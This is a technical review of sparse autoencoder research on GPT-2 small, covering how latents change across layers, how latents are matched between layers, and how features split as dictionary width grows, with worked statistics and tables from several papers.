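Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, counted the latents in Bloom's suite that respond to one word. They took the 20 strongest activations of each latent and computed two numbers. With *v*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>2</sub> for the two highest values, the first is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}$$

The second, purity, is the share of the 20 that belong to the most common word, counting variants such as "Follow" and "followed" as one word. A latent qualified if its gap was at least 0.3, its purity was at least 0.6, and its top token began with a space, as most whole words do. A layer 0 latent for "Manhattan", for example, has a gap of 0.48 and a purity of 0.87.

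| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-word latents | 331 | 17 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Of the 364 latents that qualified, 91% are at layer 0. But the test is so strict that these counts are a poor measure of how many word-level latents there are. At layer 0 a latent can respond only to the token and its position, yet only 1.3% of the latents there pass. Without the leading-space requirement, the total rises to 4,227. The gap requirement also seems to exclude some obvious cases. If the 20 activations can include the same word several times, as the purity measure implies, a latent that fired equally strongly on every "jaw" would have a gap of zero and fail.

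Word-level latents are certainly more common in the middle layers than the table suggests. When Cho and colleagues looked for latents at layers 5 and 6 with nearly the same direction, the closest pairs were mostly latents for single names, such as "Cruz", "Matt" and "Scott". The table has only two single-word latents at each of those layers. The decline after layer 0 is in a narrow type of latent with one unusually strong response.

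The change is also sharpest at the start of the model by a broader measure, the overlap between the main decoder directions of neighbouring layers. For each dictionary, Cho and colleagues found the 50-dimensional subspace that captures most of the variation in its decoder directions. They averaged the cosines of the angles between the subspaces of neighbouring layers, so identical subspaces score 1. Layers 0 and 1 score 0.26, barely above the score of about 0.22 expected for two random 50-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space. Later pairs of neighbouring layers score above 0.9. Block 0 is the first to mix in information from other tokens, and its output seems to use largely different directions from the embeddings it receives.

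### Active latents at each layer

In Bloom's suite, L0 rises at every step from layer 0 to layer 9, then falls from 71.1 to 53.8 at layer 10. (Bloom's summary gives an L0 of about 5 for the first layer, but the table in the same post gives 12.24.)

Bloom also reports the sum of the latent values on an average token. Dividing it by L0 gives the average strength of an active latent:

| Layer | Sum of latent values | L0 | Average strength |
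|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 | 12.2 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 41.0 | 14.7 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 108.6 | 43.6 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 198.4 | 71.1 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 215.1 | 53.8 | 4.0 |
| 11 | 270.1 | 59.2 | 4.6 |

From layer 1 to layer 9, the dictionaries reconstruct activations with larger norms mainly by using more latents, rather than by activating latents more strongly. At layers 10 and 11, they use fewer latents at higher strengths. The average strengths include the first token of each passage, where activations have very large norms, so they overstate the strength on ordinary tokens.

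As L0 rises, latents fire more often, about six times as often at layer 9 as at layer 0. That alone will probably give them broader labels, even if the activations contain no broader features. Comparing layers fairly therefore requires dictionaries with the same L0.

### OpenAI's comparison at a fixed sparsity

Gao and colleagues compared the layers of GPT-2 small using 32,768 latents and *k* = 32 at every layer, so the average latent fires equally often at every depth. They applied three of the tests described earlier.

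Short token patterns explained early latents better than late ones. This supports the idea that early latents depend on nearby tokens and later ones on wider context, although a pattern can also fail to explain a latent because the latent has no coherent meaning.

Later layers did better on the 61 classification tasks, which include sentiment, topic and occupation. GPT-2 small has to combine information from several tokens to represent properties like these, so a single latent in an early layer is less likely to capture one of them.

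Removing a latent from a later layer also changed the scores of fewer vocabulary tokens. That fits with late latents being closer to specific predictions, but being nearer the output could produce the same trend even if the latents were no more specific. About nine blocks can spread the effects of a change at layer 2 over many tokens, while hardly any blocks remain after a change at layer 10.

Gao and colleagues also noticed that the distribution of a latent's values often had several peaks, especially in early layers. This may be because an early latent's value depends mostly on the current token, so each of the main tokens that activate it produces its own peak. In later layers, context would blur the peaks together.

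### Two groups of latents at layer 8

Some latents are still tied to particular tokens at layer 8. Gao and colleagues found signs of two groups of latents at that layer, which read from different parts of the residual stream.

They started from the encoder weights, a matrix *W* with one row per latent and one column per dimension of the stream. If two groups of latents read from entirely separate subspaces, some rotation of the stream and reordering of the latents would turn *W* into two blocks with zeros elsewhere. Nobody knows the right rotation in advance, but the singular value decomposition gets around this:

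$$W = U \Sigma V^\top$$

Rotating the stream changes *V* but not *U*, so the blocks should be visible in *U* once similar rows are next to each other. Gao and colleagues rescaled the rows to length 1, squared their entries and measured the distances between them. They then arranged the latents along a line using UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in few dimensions.

Two groups appeared, with a fuzzy boundary. About 25% of the latents read mostly from a subspace with about 25% of the dimensions, or some 190 of the 768. The other 75% read mostly from the remaining dimensions. Latents in the smaller group seemed by eye to fire on a less varied set of tokens, so Gao and colleagues measured the effective number of tokens for each latent:

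$$m_i = \exp\left(-\sum_v a_{i,v} \ln a_{i,v}\right)$$

Here *a<sub>i,v</sub>* is the share of latent *i*'s average squared activation that belongs to vocabulary token *v*. (The paper's formula omits the minus sign.) A latent that responds equally to four tokens has *m* = 4. If one of the four has 97% of the total and the others have 1% each, *m* is about 1.2.

Every latent in the smaller group had an effective number below 100, while some in the larger group reached 1,000. The larger group may also contain many latents with few tokens, so the groups are not simply word latents and context latents. The method may also partly explain the split. Latents in the smaller group tend to have longer encoder vectors, and Gao and colleagues note that this difference can itself cause the decomposition to separate them.

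A quarter of the latents at layer 8 respond to fewer than 100 tokens each, while Cho and colleagues' test accepts only one latent at that layer of Bloom's suite. Both results can be true because a latent for every form of "walk" and "run" could respond to fewer than 100 tokens and still fail the test. But they give very different impressions of how much token-level information remains.

### What latents promote

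The measures above mostly concern when latents fire. Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, looked at what latents write. The logit lens reads a model's intermediate activations as if they were final ones. The original version applies the model's final normalisation to an activation, then converts the result into a score for every vocabulary token (*SAEs Are Good for Steering*, 2025). Bloom and Lin applied the conversion to decoder directions instead.

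The results are the scores *s<sub>v</sub>* behind the promoted and suppressed tokens on Neuronpedia's pages, but Bloom and Lin used the whole set and not only the top and bottom ten. With *μ* for the mean of the scores, *σ* for their standard deviation and *V* for the number of tokens, the statistics are

$$\text{skewness} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_v \left(\frac{s_v - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^3, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_v \left(\frac{s_v - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

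If the skewness is positive, the extreme scores are mostly high and the latent mainly promotes tokens, while negative skewness means it mainly suppresses them. Kurtosis measures how much a few extreme scores dominate, and is 3 for a normal distribution. Some work, including *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), subtracts 3 so that a normal distribution has a value of zero.

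Suppose the vocabulary has ten tokens. If a latent gives one token a score of 3 and the other nine a score of −1/3, the scores have mean 0, standard deviation 1, skewness 2.7 and kurtosis 8.1. Reversing all the signs changes the skewness to −2.7 and doesn't affect the kurtosis. If the latent instead gives five tokens a score of 1 and five a score of −1, the skewness is 0 and the kurtosis is 1.

Bloom and Lin described four types of latent at layer 8. They adapted most of the names from *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, where Gurnee and colleagues sorted neurons in a similar way.

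| Type | Statistics | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Local context | High kurtosis, low standard deviation | Promotes a few tokens, such as closing brackets or quotation marks |
| Prediction | High skewness, standard deviation of 0.03–0.07 | Promotes a set of tokens, such as digits or one form of verbs |
| Suppression | Negative skewness, low kurtosis | Suppresses a set of tokens |
| Partition | High standard deviation, positive skewness, low kurtosis | Separates tokens by leading space or capital letter |

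Bloom and Lin set no exact thresholds and did not count the latents of each type. They were also unsure whether suppression and partition latents were distinct.

To identify the set of tokens that a latent promotes, they borrowed a test from genetics. Researchers there rank genes by activity and check whether a known set, such as the genes for insulin signalling, gathers near the top. Token set enrichment analysis does the same with tokens:

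1. Choose a set of tokens, such as verbs ending in "ing".
2. Rank the whole vocabulary by the latent's scores.
3. Go down the ranking, adding to a running total for each token in the set and subtracting for each token outside it.
4. Use the peak of the total as the enrichment score.

In the simplest version, each token in the set adds 1/(number of tokens in the set) to a running total, and each other token subtracts 1/(number of tokens outside the set). For example, if there are ten tokens and the three in the set rank first, second and fourth, the total rises to 0.67, falls to 0.52 and then peaks at 0.86. If those three ranked first, second and third, the peak would be 1.

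In the test, latent 89 at layer 8 scored highly for a set of 2,775 tokens written entirely in capitals, and a histogram of its scores confirmed that it promotes many of them. The ten top tokens on its dashboard were too few to show this, suggesting only that it promotes pairs of capital letters after a space. Its activations on Neuronpedia supported the broader reading, because the latent also seemed to improve the model's predictions before longer words in capitals.

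High scores can also be misleading. Latent 18006 scored well for both past-tense verbs and past participles, but the two sets overlap too much for the test to separate them. Latent 2896 promotes male terms in general, including "Mr", rather than only the boys' names its score suggested, and it often fires on punctuation after "he" or "his". Bloom and Lin tested only the 5,000 latents with the highest skewness and did not calculate how often such scores would arise by chance.

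Another latent, 18206, combines early and late behaviour. It promotes girls' names and also fires on them, most strongly on the second piece of a name that the tokenizer has split. It fires on "ole" in "Carole", but not on "ole" alone. Layer 8 therefore still contains information about which word several fragments form, as well as predictions about what comes next.

### Reading the same statistics at other layers

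Bloom and Lin plotted skewness and kurtosis for all twelve layers but examined only layer 8 in detail. They did not show whether prediction latents become more common with depth. Layers are also hard to compare because the same scores mean different things at different depths.

At the input of block 0, high scores mostly identify the current token. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score possible next tokens, so a direction that represents a token at the input also raises that token's score. For example, a layer 0 latent that Neuronpedia labels as the number 100 gives " 100" a score of 3.11, followed by " 1000" at 2.13 and " 200" at 2.04. This latent probably represents the current token rather than a prediction that another 100 comes next.

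Latent 1000 at layer 5, which Neuronpedia associates with units of measurement, seems more like a prediction of the next token. The tokens it promotes include "hz", "pm", "IU" and " apiece", all of which can follow a number. Its highest score is only 0.99, so of these two latents, the one at layer 0 has the stronger direct effect, even though that effect matters least as a prediction there.

The same problem affects one of Cho and colleagues' results. For 89% of their single-word latents, the token the latent promoted most was the word that activated it, compared with 12% of other latents. They took this as evidence that these latents connect the model's input to its output. But most of the single-word latents are at layer 0, and GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to compute output logits, so the result largely repeats their finding that the latents' directions resemble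 token embeddings.

The logit lens also leaves out what later blocks do with a direction, which matters most in early layers because more blocks follow. *Query Lens* extends the method to these indirect effects and to the inputs that activate a latent. It found coherent sets of tokens for some latents that the logit lens could not explain. An early latent without a clear list of promoted tokens may therefore still have a clear role.

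### Real change and effects of training

Part of the change follows from the architecture. The input of block 0 contains no information about other tokens, so an autoencoder trained there cannot learn a latent for thanks and apologies, which has to combine information across tokens. Changing the autoencoder's width or sparsity penalty would not help.

Further evidence comes from keeping the dictionary fixed and changing the layer. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* applied a layer 8 dictionary to other layers without retraining it:

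| Layer | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance unexplained | 77% | 47% | 30% | 14% | 25% | 138% |

Differences in training can't explain these results, because there was only one training run. At layer 10, the dictionary did worse than always returning the average activation, but the activations could have changed in length or average position without acquiring new features. One latent that fired on 1–3% of tokens at layer 8 fired on 84–99% at layer 10, including ordinary tokens such as commas and "the". A general shift in the activations probably pushed it over its threshold, since it is unlikely to have become relevant to nearly all text within two blocks. Cho and colleagues found that the main decoder directions change little between neighbouring layers after layer 1, which also suggests that much of the misfit comes from shifts like this.

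The fixed L1 coefficient and longer activations can't explain the general shift from latents that respond to tokens to latents that respond to context. OpenAI's dictionaries have no L1 penalty and rescale every activation to the same length, yet token patterns still explain their later latents less well than earlier ones. L0 also rises in Ge and colleagues' suite, which rescales activations too.

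The fall in L0 at layer 10 is less certain, because Ge and colleagues' suite shows no similar drop. The fall may come from how Bloom's code rescaled the reconstruction error. If the code divided the error by the variance, the pressure for sparsity would have been greatest in the last layers, where activations have the largest norms.

Dictionary width is harder to rule out as a reason that later latents look broader, because Bloom and OpenAI both used the same width at every layer. If later activations contain more features, as *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders* suggests, each latent in a dictionary of fixed size has to cover more of them.

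Width probably can't explain the sudden change after layer 0, however. Cho and colleagues found that single-word latents made up 0.8% of a dictionary four times as wide as the residual stream and 1.48% of one 32 times as wide, the width of Bloom's. (Both percentages are a total over all layers divided by the width of one dictionary.) An eightfold increase in width less than doubled their share, whereas their number fell by 95% from layer 0 to layer 1 at the same width. There is no comparable evidence for the slower change from phrases to topics, but using wider dictionaries in later layers would help show whether width explains it.

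Some early latents may also be less fully trained than later ones. Gao and colleagues found that early layers needed noticeably more tokens before training converged, but Bloom used 300 million tokens for every layer.

Even where latents really change with depth, they don't all become broader. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Lerner, Balcells and colleagues) reports that many latents carry over from one layer to the next and that some become more specialised in later layers.

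## Whether the same latent recurs across layers

If the same latent recurs across layers, Bloom's suite contains fewer distinct features than latents. Its twelve dictionaries of 24,576 latents each contain 294,912 in total, or about 277,000 without the dead ones. The residual stream carries information forward, so a feature present from layer 0 to layer 11 could take up twelve of these latents. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* points out this redundancy.

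Bloom trained each dictionary separately, so latent 100 at layer 5 has no special connection to latent 100 at layer 6. Finding latents that recur across layers requires matching them after training.

### Three ways to match latents

The method that takes the least compute uses no text. It compares a latent's decoder direction with those at another layer and picks the one with the highest cosine similarity. This can miss a true match if the model represents the same property in a different direction at the next layer. It can also produce false matches, because two latents may write similar directions but fire on different tokens. The results depend heavily on the threshold. Cho and colleagues count a cosine of 0.3 as a match, although two directions with that cosine are about 73 degrees apart and share only 9% of their squared length.

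A second method compares when latents fire. Lerner and colleagues applied it to every pair of latents in neighbouring layers of Bloom's suite, about 6 billion pairs, on 10 million tokens from the Pile. For each pair, they calculated the Pearson correlation between the two latents' activations, plus three simpler measures that treat a latent as active if it reaches at least 20% of its maximum.

Suppose the earlier latent is active on 100 tokens, the later one on 80, and both on 76:

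| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity: how much the two sets of tokens overlap | 76/104 | 0.73 |
| Sufficiency: how often the later latent is active when the earlier one is | 76/100 | 0.76 |
| Necessity: how often the earlier latent is active when the later one is | 76/80 | 0.95 |
| Pearson correlation, if both latents are rare and always fire at the same strength | 76/√(100 × 80) | 0.85 |

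The high necessity and lower sufficiency suggest that the later latent is a narrower version of the earlier one, which a single similarity score would not show.

Correlation can also mislead, because a latent for the name "Obama" and one for whatever follows "Barack" could fire on nearly the same tokens without representing the same thing. Correlations between rare latents are also less reliable. Between layers 4 and 5, 86% of pairs fired together ten times or fewer in the 10 million tokens. Using ten times as much text changed the correlations by only 0.0002 on average, but most correlations are close to zero, so this average is weak evidence about how stable the few strong ones are.

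The third method is to intervene. Lerner and colleagues set one latent to zero, added back the dictionary's reconstruction error so that nothing else changed, and measured the effect on a latent at the next layer. Pairs with higher similarity scores tended to show larger effects, but the relationship was weak. One reason is that two earlier latents may each be enough to activate a later one, so removing only one of them has no effect. A strong effect also doesn't prove that two latents are the same, since a latent for the Baltic region might help activate one for Estonia.

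### One word across seven layers

Lerner and colleagues give an example of a latent that seems to recur at seven consecutive layers:

| Layer | Latent | Correlation with the next latent | Automatic label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21891 | 0.97 | Panic and anxiety |
| 1 | 19235 | 0.99 | Intense fear or alarm |
| 2 | 20272 | 0.99 | The word "panic" |
| 3 | 18762 | 0.99 | Fear or distress |
| 4 | 17895 | 0.98 | Urgency or crisis |
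| 5 | 21017 | 0.96 | The concept of panic |

The last correlation is with a latent at layer 6. The correlations suggest that all seven latents respond to nearly the same tokens and that the labels vary because the explainer, GPT-3.5, described them differently. Someone reading only the labels might think that the model moves from anxiety to a word and then to a concept. In another pair, with a correlation of 0.99, the labels mention cushioning and flat surfaces, but the earlier latent fires on "pad" and "pads".

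High correlations between adjacent layers don't guarantee a high correlation between distant ones. If the small differences from one layer to the next are unrelated to each other, the correlation between layers 0 and 6 is about 0.89, the product of the six adjacent-layer correlations. If the differences are all in the same direction, it could be as low as 0.40, because a correlation is the cosine of an angle and the six angles add up to at most 66 degrees. The best way to confirm that a latent persists over many layers is therefore to compare the first and last of those layers directly.

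### How many latents persist, appear or vanish

Lerner and colleagues chose a correlation threshold of about 0.95 by judging whether pairs of labels meant the same thing and adjusting the cutoff accordingly. By this standard, more than half of the latents appear or disappear at each layer, and up to 80% do in later layers.

Cho and colleagues matched latents in the same suite using a cosine threshold and got different results. Only 13% of layer 0 latents have a match at layer 1, but 84% of layer 1 latents have one at layer 2. From layer 2 on, 60–70% of each layer's latents have a match at the next layer.

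Matching latents by decoder direction and matching them by when they fire can give different results. The panic latents at layers 0 and 1 fire together almost perfectly, even though decoder directions change most between these layers. Matching by direction can therefore miss latents that keep their role while the model's representation changes. In later layers, the cosine threshold accepts pairs that fire on quite different tokens. Cho and colleagues found that the average similarity between labels was 0.68 for the most similar directions and 0.16 for the least similar.

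A latent may also lack a match because the next dictionary fails to capture a feature that is still in the stream. Lerner and colleagues tested this by checking whether the directions of latents that seemed to disappear showed up in the next dictionary's reconstruction error. They found no sign of this and concluded that the features had probably gone, perhaps by splitting or merging. But the test would miss a feature that had moved to a new direction, or one that the next dictionary reconstructs from several latents.

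Some latents do seem to combine. When a layer 2 latent for Estonia was active, two layer 1 latents, one for the Baltic region and one for Estonia, were active at least 99.9% of the time. Lerner and colleagues compare this to an AND gate. Two layer 0 latents for names containing "Life" almost always led to activity in a layer 1 latent for "Life", which resembles an OR gate.

Neither example demonstrates a full logic gate, because necessity and sufficiency each cover only one direction. An AND gate must also be active whenever both inputs are on, and an OR gate must also be inactive when both are off. The paper also doesn't count how many latents combine in these ways.

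Other latents become narrower in later layers. A layer 2 latent fires on "evidence" in law, economics and science, while a related one at layer 4 responds mainly to evidence in court. Lerner and colleagues found such families of related latents with algorithms that detect closely connected groups in a network. But a group isn't necessarily a single feature, since one combined the names "Allen" and "Adams".

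GPT-2 Large, a bigger model from the same family, shows similar patterns. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) follows a latent for praise from layer 14 to layer 17. Even in this clear case, the strongest successor accounts for only 27–31% of the latent's total correspondence at each step. Another latent, for speech, splits into one for what someone said and one for who said it.

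### Matches between distant layers

Matching becomes much less reliable when the layers are further apart. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, trained their own top-k dictionaries for GPT-2 small and compared several matching methods. Their own method describes each latent by the tokens on which it fires most strongly. It takes the model's activations for those tokens at a single layer and measures how far one latent's set of activations would have to move to match the other's.

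They sampled 100 matched pairs for each comparison, had a language model write a description of each latent, and asked it whether the two descriptions were similar:

| Method | Layers 5 and 6 | Layers 5 and 11 | Layers 0 and 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving sets of points | 68% | 23% | 17% |
| Cosine similarity, matched directly | 66% | 20% | 12% |
| Cosine similarity, matched layer by layer | – | 8% | 5% |
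| Estimated causal effect | 9% | 11% | 6% |

These methods return the closest candidate even when no good match exists, so some of the failures probably involve latents that have no counterpart. The figures also depend on the descriptions, which can be wrong.

Matching layer by layer does worse than matching directly because mistakes accumulate. If 66% of matches are right at each of the six steps from layer 5 to layer 11, and the mistakes are independent, about 8% of the chains are right throughout, which is what Cao and colleagues observed. The low scores for causal effect fit the earlier warning that one latent can influence another without having the same meaning.

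### Where a latent comes from

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, used cosine similarity to ask which part of a block produced a latent. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, not GPT-2 small. For a latent with direction *f* at the end of a block, they calculated

$$s^{(P)} = \max_k \left(f \cdot d_k^{(P)}\right)$$

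where *P* is the residual stream before the block, the attention output or the MLP output, and the *d<sub>k</sub>* are the decoder directions of the dictionary for that place. The scores suggest where the latent came from:

- A high score only for the earlier stream suggests that the block passed the feature on unchanged.
- High scores for the earlier stream and for attention or the MLP suggest that the block modified an existing feature.
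- A high score only for attention or the MLP suggests a new feature.
- Low scores everywhere leave the origin unexplained.

When Laptev and colleagues checked these matches on real text, the largest group of latents fired when none of their supposed sources did. The same latent could also seem to have different sources in different contexts. Removing the closest match switched off the later latent more often than removing a random one of the five closest, so the matches carry causal information. But when a latent had several active sources, they usually had to remove all of them to switch it off.

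In Gemma's later layers, fewer latents seemed new and more came from the earlier residual stream. Cho and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of Gemma's latents lacked a match at later steps, compared with 30–40% in GPT-2 small, so results from Gemma may not hold for GPT-2 small. OpenAI's suite has dictionaries for all the places this method needs, so researchers could repeat the experiment on GPT-2 small.

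### One dictionary for every layer

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) avoided the need for matching by training a single top-k dictionary on the outputs of all of a model's blocks, with each layer's activation as a separate training example. If a feature keeps the same direction across layers, one latent can represent it throughout the model. They mostly studied Pythia models but also trained a dictionary for GPT-2 small with 49,152 latents and *k* = 32.

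The shared dictionary has one sixth as many latents as Bloom's suite. It still left only 9.3% of the variance unexplained, which suggests that much of what twelve separate dictionaries learn can be shared. But it raised the model's loss by 0.76 on average, about three times as much as the worst of Bloom's dictionaries. Some of that gap may come from the different test text and from including the final block's output, but the shared dictionary is still not as good as the suite.

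Lawson and colleagues expected latents to switch on at some layer and stay on. Instead, most latents were active at several layers over a large sample of text, but usually at only one layer for a given token. They measured this by treating a latent's activity as a distribution over layers:

$$P(\text{layer } \ell \mid \text{token } t, \text{latent } j) = \frac{h_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} h_j(x_{t,\ell'})}$$

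Here *h<sub>j</sub>*(*x<sub>t,ℓ</sub>*) is the value of latent *j* for token *t* at layer *ℓ*. Suppose a latent fires only at layer 5 on one token and only at layer 9 on another, with equal strength. The variance over layers is zero for each token separately, but 4 when the two tokens are pooled.

Across the models, the variance for a typical latent over all tokens was 54–88% of the total variance over all latents. The variance within a single token was only about 1–10% of the latent's own variance. This second figure alone doesn't prove that latents fire at only one layer, because in a 12-layer model with activity spread evenly over the layers, a latent that fired equally at three neighbouring layers on each token would score about 6–10%. The plots for an example sentence are stronger evidence, since they show most latents active at a single layer. The plots for GPT-2 small look similar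 to those for Pythia.

This seems to conflict with the panic latents, which fire on nearly the same tokens at seven layers. But those latents come from separate dictionaries, which can adjust their directions and thresholds at each layer. A shared latent has the same weights at every layer, and it may also drop out of the top *k* when other latents activate more strongly.

Lawson and colleagues tested whether changes in representation between layers explained the result. For some Pythia models, they first applied a learned transformation to make each layer's activations more like the last layer's. Latents then spread over more layers on a single token but over fewer in the whole sample, so changes in representation explain at most part of the result. They also looked for copies of the same latent at different layers by searching for latents with similar directions, and found few. This search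 would miss copies whose directions had changed.

The amount of repetition also depends on how the dictionaries are trained. *ReSAE* (2026) reports that a modified training method reduced the similarity between decoder directions at different layers of Gemma-2-9B, however far apart the layers were.

### How many distinct features there could be

The published shares allow a rough estimate of how many distinct groups of matching latents Bloom's suite contains. The count starts at 294,912, with each latent in its own group, and falls by one for each match between neighbouring layers, as long as each latent has at most one match at the next layer.

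| Assumption | Matches | Groups left |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of at least 0.95, half of latents matched at every step | 135,000 | 160,000 |
| Correlation of at least 0.95, one fifth matched at every step | 54,000 | 241,000 |
| Cosine of at least 0.3, using Cho and colleagues' shares | 157,000–179,000 | 116,000–138,000 |

Based on Lerner and colleagues' results, the number probably falls between the figures in the first two rows. Leaving out dead latents would lower each figure by up to 18,000. By these criteria, latents often recur in neighbouring layers, but removing the repeats would still leave more latents than one dictionary contains.

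The number of groups is not the number of features. The latents at the two ends of a long chain may have little in common, and a feature that one dictionary misses may be counted twice if it returns at a later layer. There is also no obvious way to count splits and merges. If latents for sheep and for the word "Lamb" feed into a later latent for lamb, there could be one, two or three features. The true number of features could exceed 294,912 if many latents each combine several features.

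## Whether other widths and training runs find the same latents

In experiments on GPT-2 small, wider dictionaries add latents but also replace many of the ones found in narrower dictionaries. Two training runs at the same width agree closely in some settings and poorly in others. These differences are not what we would expect if a dictionary contained the model's own features at a given layer. In that case, a second dictionary of the same width for that layer should contain the same latents in a different order, and a wider one should contain all of them plus others.

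### Eight widths at layer 8

In July 2024, Bloom's *Feature Splitting for GPT2-Small* released eight dictionaries of different widths for the input of block 8. The narrowest has 768 latents, as many as the residual stream has dimensions, and the width doubles from each one to the next. Bloom trained all eight with the same amount of text, passage length, learning rate and L1 coefficient as the main suite. The figures below come from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, by Leask, Bussmann and colleagues. The last column gives the loss recovered relative to replacing the stream with its average activation. That does less damage than replacing it with zeros, so the score is stricter.

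| Width | L0 | Squared error | Loss recovered, against zeros | Loss recovered, against the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% | 87.6% |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 95.5% | 93.7% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 96.5% | 94.9% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 97.5% | 96.3% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 97.8% | 96.7% |
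| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% | 97.0% |

The first doubling of width cuts the squared error by 18% and the last by 6%. The error is still falling at the greatest width, so the series doesn't show a width at which the list of latents is complete. From 3,072 latents upwards, L0 barely changes, so wider dictionaries use about the same number of latents per token, drawn from a larger set. The average latent fires on one token in 22 in the narrowest dictionary and on one in about 2,200 in the widest.

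One of the eight has the same width, layer and listed settings as the layer 8 dictionary in Bloom's main suite, but its L0 is 43 instead of 67. Some unlisted change, perhaps in the training code, must have caused the difference, so two dictionaries with the same description can be quite different.

### How a latent splits

The standard example of feature splitting comes from Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic. In a narrow dictionary for another model, they found one latent that fired on base64 text. A wider dictionary had three latents in its place: one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ASCII text.

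Some latents don't split when the width doubles. In Bloom's series, latent 0 of the narrowest dictionary and latent 1290 of the next one both fire on "with" and promote similar tokens, and their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.99.

A commenter on Bussmann, Leask and colleagues' *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (2024), the forum post that preceded the paper, pointed out that latents can split for two reasons. The new latents may be separate variations on a concept, like species within a genus, which should rarely fire together, or directions within a single multidimensional feature, which should often fire together. The commenter suggested the days of the week as a test case. If GPT-2 small arranges the days around a ring in a plane, a single latent for day names should first split into three that span the plane, and then into seven, one for each day. The ring is plausible,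 since earlier work cited by Leask and colleagues found a cluster of GPT-2 latents whose reconstructions of weekday names form a cycle.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how many directions such a feature needs. Suppose a feature can be any point on a circle of radius 1, and only one latent may fire at a time. With *N* evenly spaced directions, the point farthest from all of them has an error of sin(π/*N*). Seven latents leave an error of up to 43%. Getting below 10% takes 32 latents, and halving the error again takes about twice as many. If two latents may fire together, three directions at 120 degrees to each other reproduce every point exactly. In general, for a feature with *d* dimensions and size *t*, of which the dictionary may use *k* < *d* latents at once, an error of at most *ε* requires

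$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where *C* doesn't depend on *ε*. The number of latents then depends on how much error the training tolerates, so it can't be a count of what the model has.

Allowing more active latents doesn't remove the problem in dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty. Dalili and Mahdavi proved that extra directions can lower the training loss even when the existing ones already span the feature, because one latent aligned with the feature incurs a smaller penalty than two that combine to represent it. Their proof doesn't cover the top-k rule.

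### Stitching a wider dictionary into a narrower one

A wider dictionary could improve on a narrower one by describing the same things more finely or by covering things that the narrower one missed. Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching to tell these apart:

1. For each latent in the wider dictionary, find the most similar decoder direction in the narrower one.
2. If the cosine similarity is 0.7 or less, class the latent as novel. Otherwise class it as a reconstruction latent.
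3. Add the novel latents to the narrower dictionary. The reconstruction is now the sum of what both sets of latents contribute, plus a weighted average of the two offsets.
4. Link each reconstruction latent to every narrow latent that it resembles by more than 0.7, and swap each linked group, so that the wide latents replace the narrow ones.

A near-copy of a latent has to replace the original, because adding it alongside counts the same feature twice. If a latent from the narrower autoencoder already contributes 1.9 towards a feature of strength 2, a duplicate raises the total to 3.8 and the error from 0.1 to 1.8.

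Bussmann and colleagues chose the threshold by adding each of the 1,536 latents from the second dictionary to the narrowest one, one at a time, and seeing what happened to the squared error:

| Highest similarity to a narrow latent | Lowers the error | Raises the error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less | 628 | 29 | 657 |
| Above 0.7 | 281 | 598 | 879 |

Leask and colleagues called their cosine threshold of 0.7 somewhat arbitrary. It correctly predicts whether adding a latent improves or worsens the reconstruction for 80% of the latents, but nearly a third of the supposed duplicates still improved it. For two dictionaries of Gemma 2 2B, they had to lower the threshold to 0.4. In support of the threshold, latents with similar directions in the two narrowest GPT-2 dictionaries usually fire similarly. Above a cosine of 0.5, the similarity of the directions accounts for 87% of the variation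 in how similarly two latents fire.

The 657 novel latents show that the narrow dictionary is incomplete. One of them, latent 903, fires on "make sure", and the most similar latents in the narrowest dictionary have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. When latent 903 is active, the narrow dictionary's error is 0.59 higher than when it is inactive, compared with 0.29 for the wider dictionary. Adding all 657 latents to the narrow dictionary lowered its error by almost 10%, roughly half the reduction from doubling its width.

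The 879 reconstruction latents are harder to reconcile with a longer list that contains the shorter one. There are only 768 narrow latents for them to resemble, so at least 111 must share a closest relative with another wide latent, as they would after a split. Some also resemble several narrow latents at once. Leask and colleagues illustrate how this could happen with three colours and three shapes. A narrow dictionary can describe a blue square with two of six latents, one for blue and one for square. A wider one can have nine latents, one for each combination, and use a single latent on each input. The penalty favours the nine, but "blue" has then disappeared from the list. (Leask and colleagues also trained small autoencoders on the decoder directions themselves to look for such combinations.)

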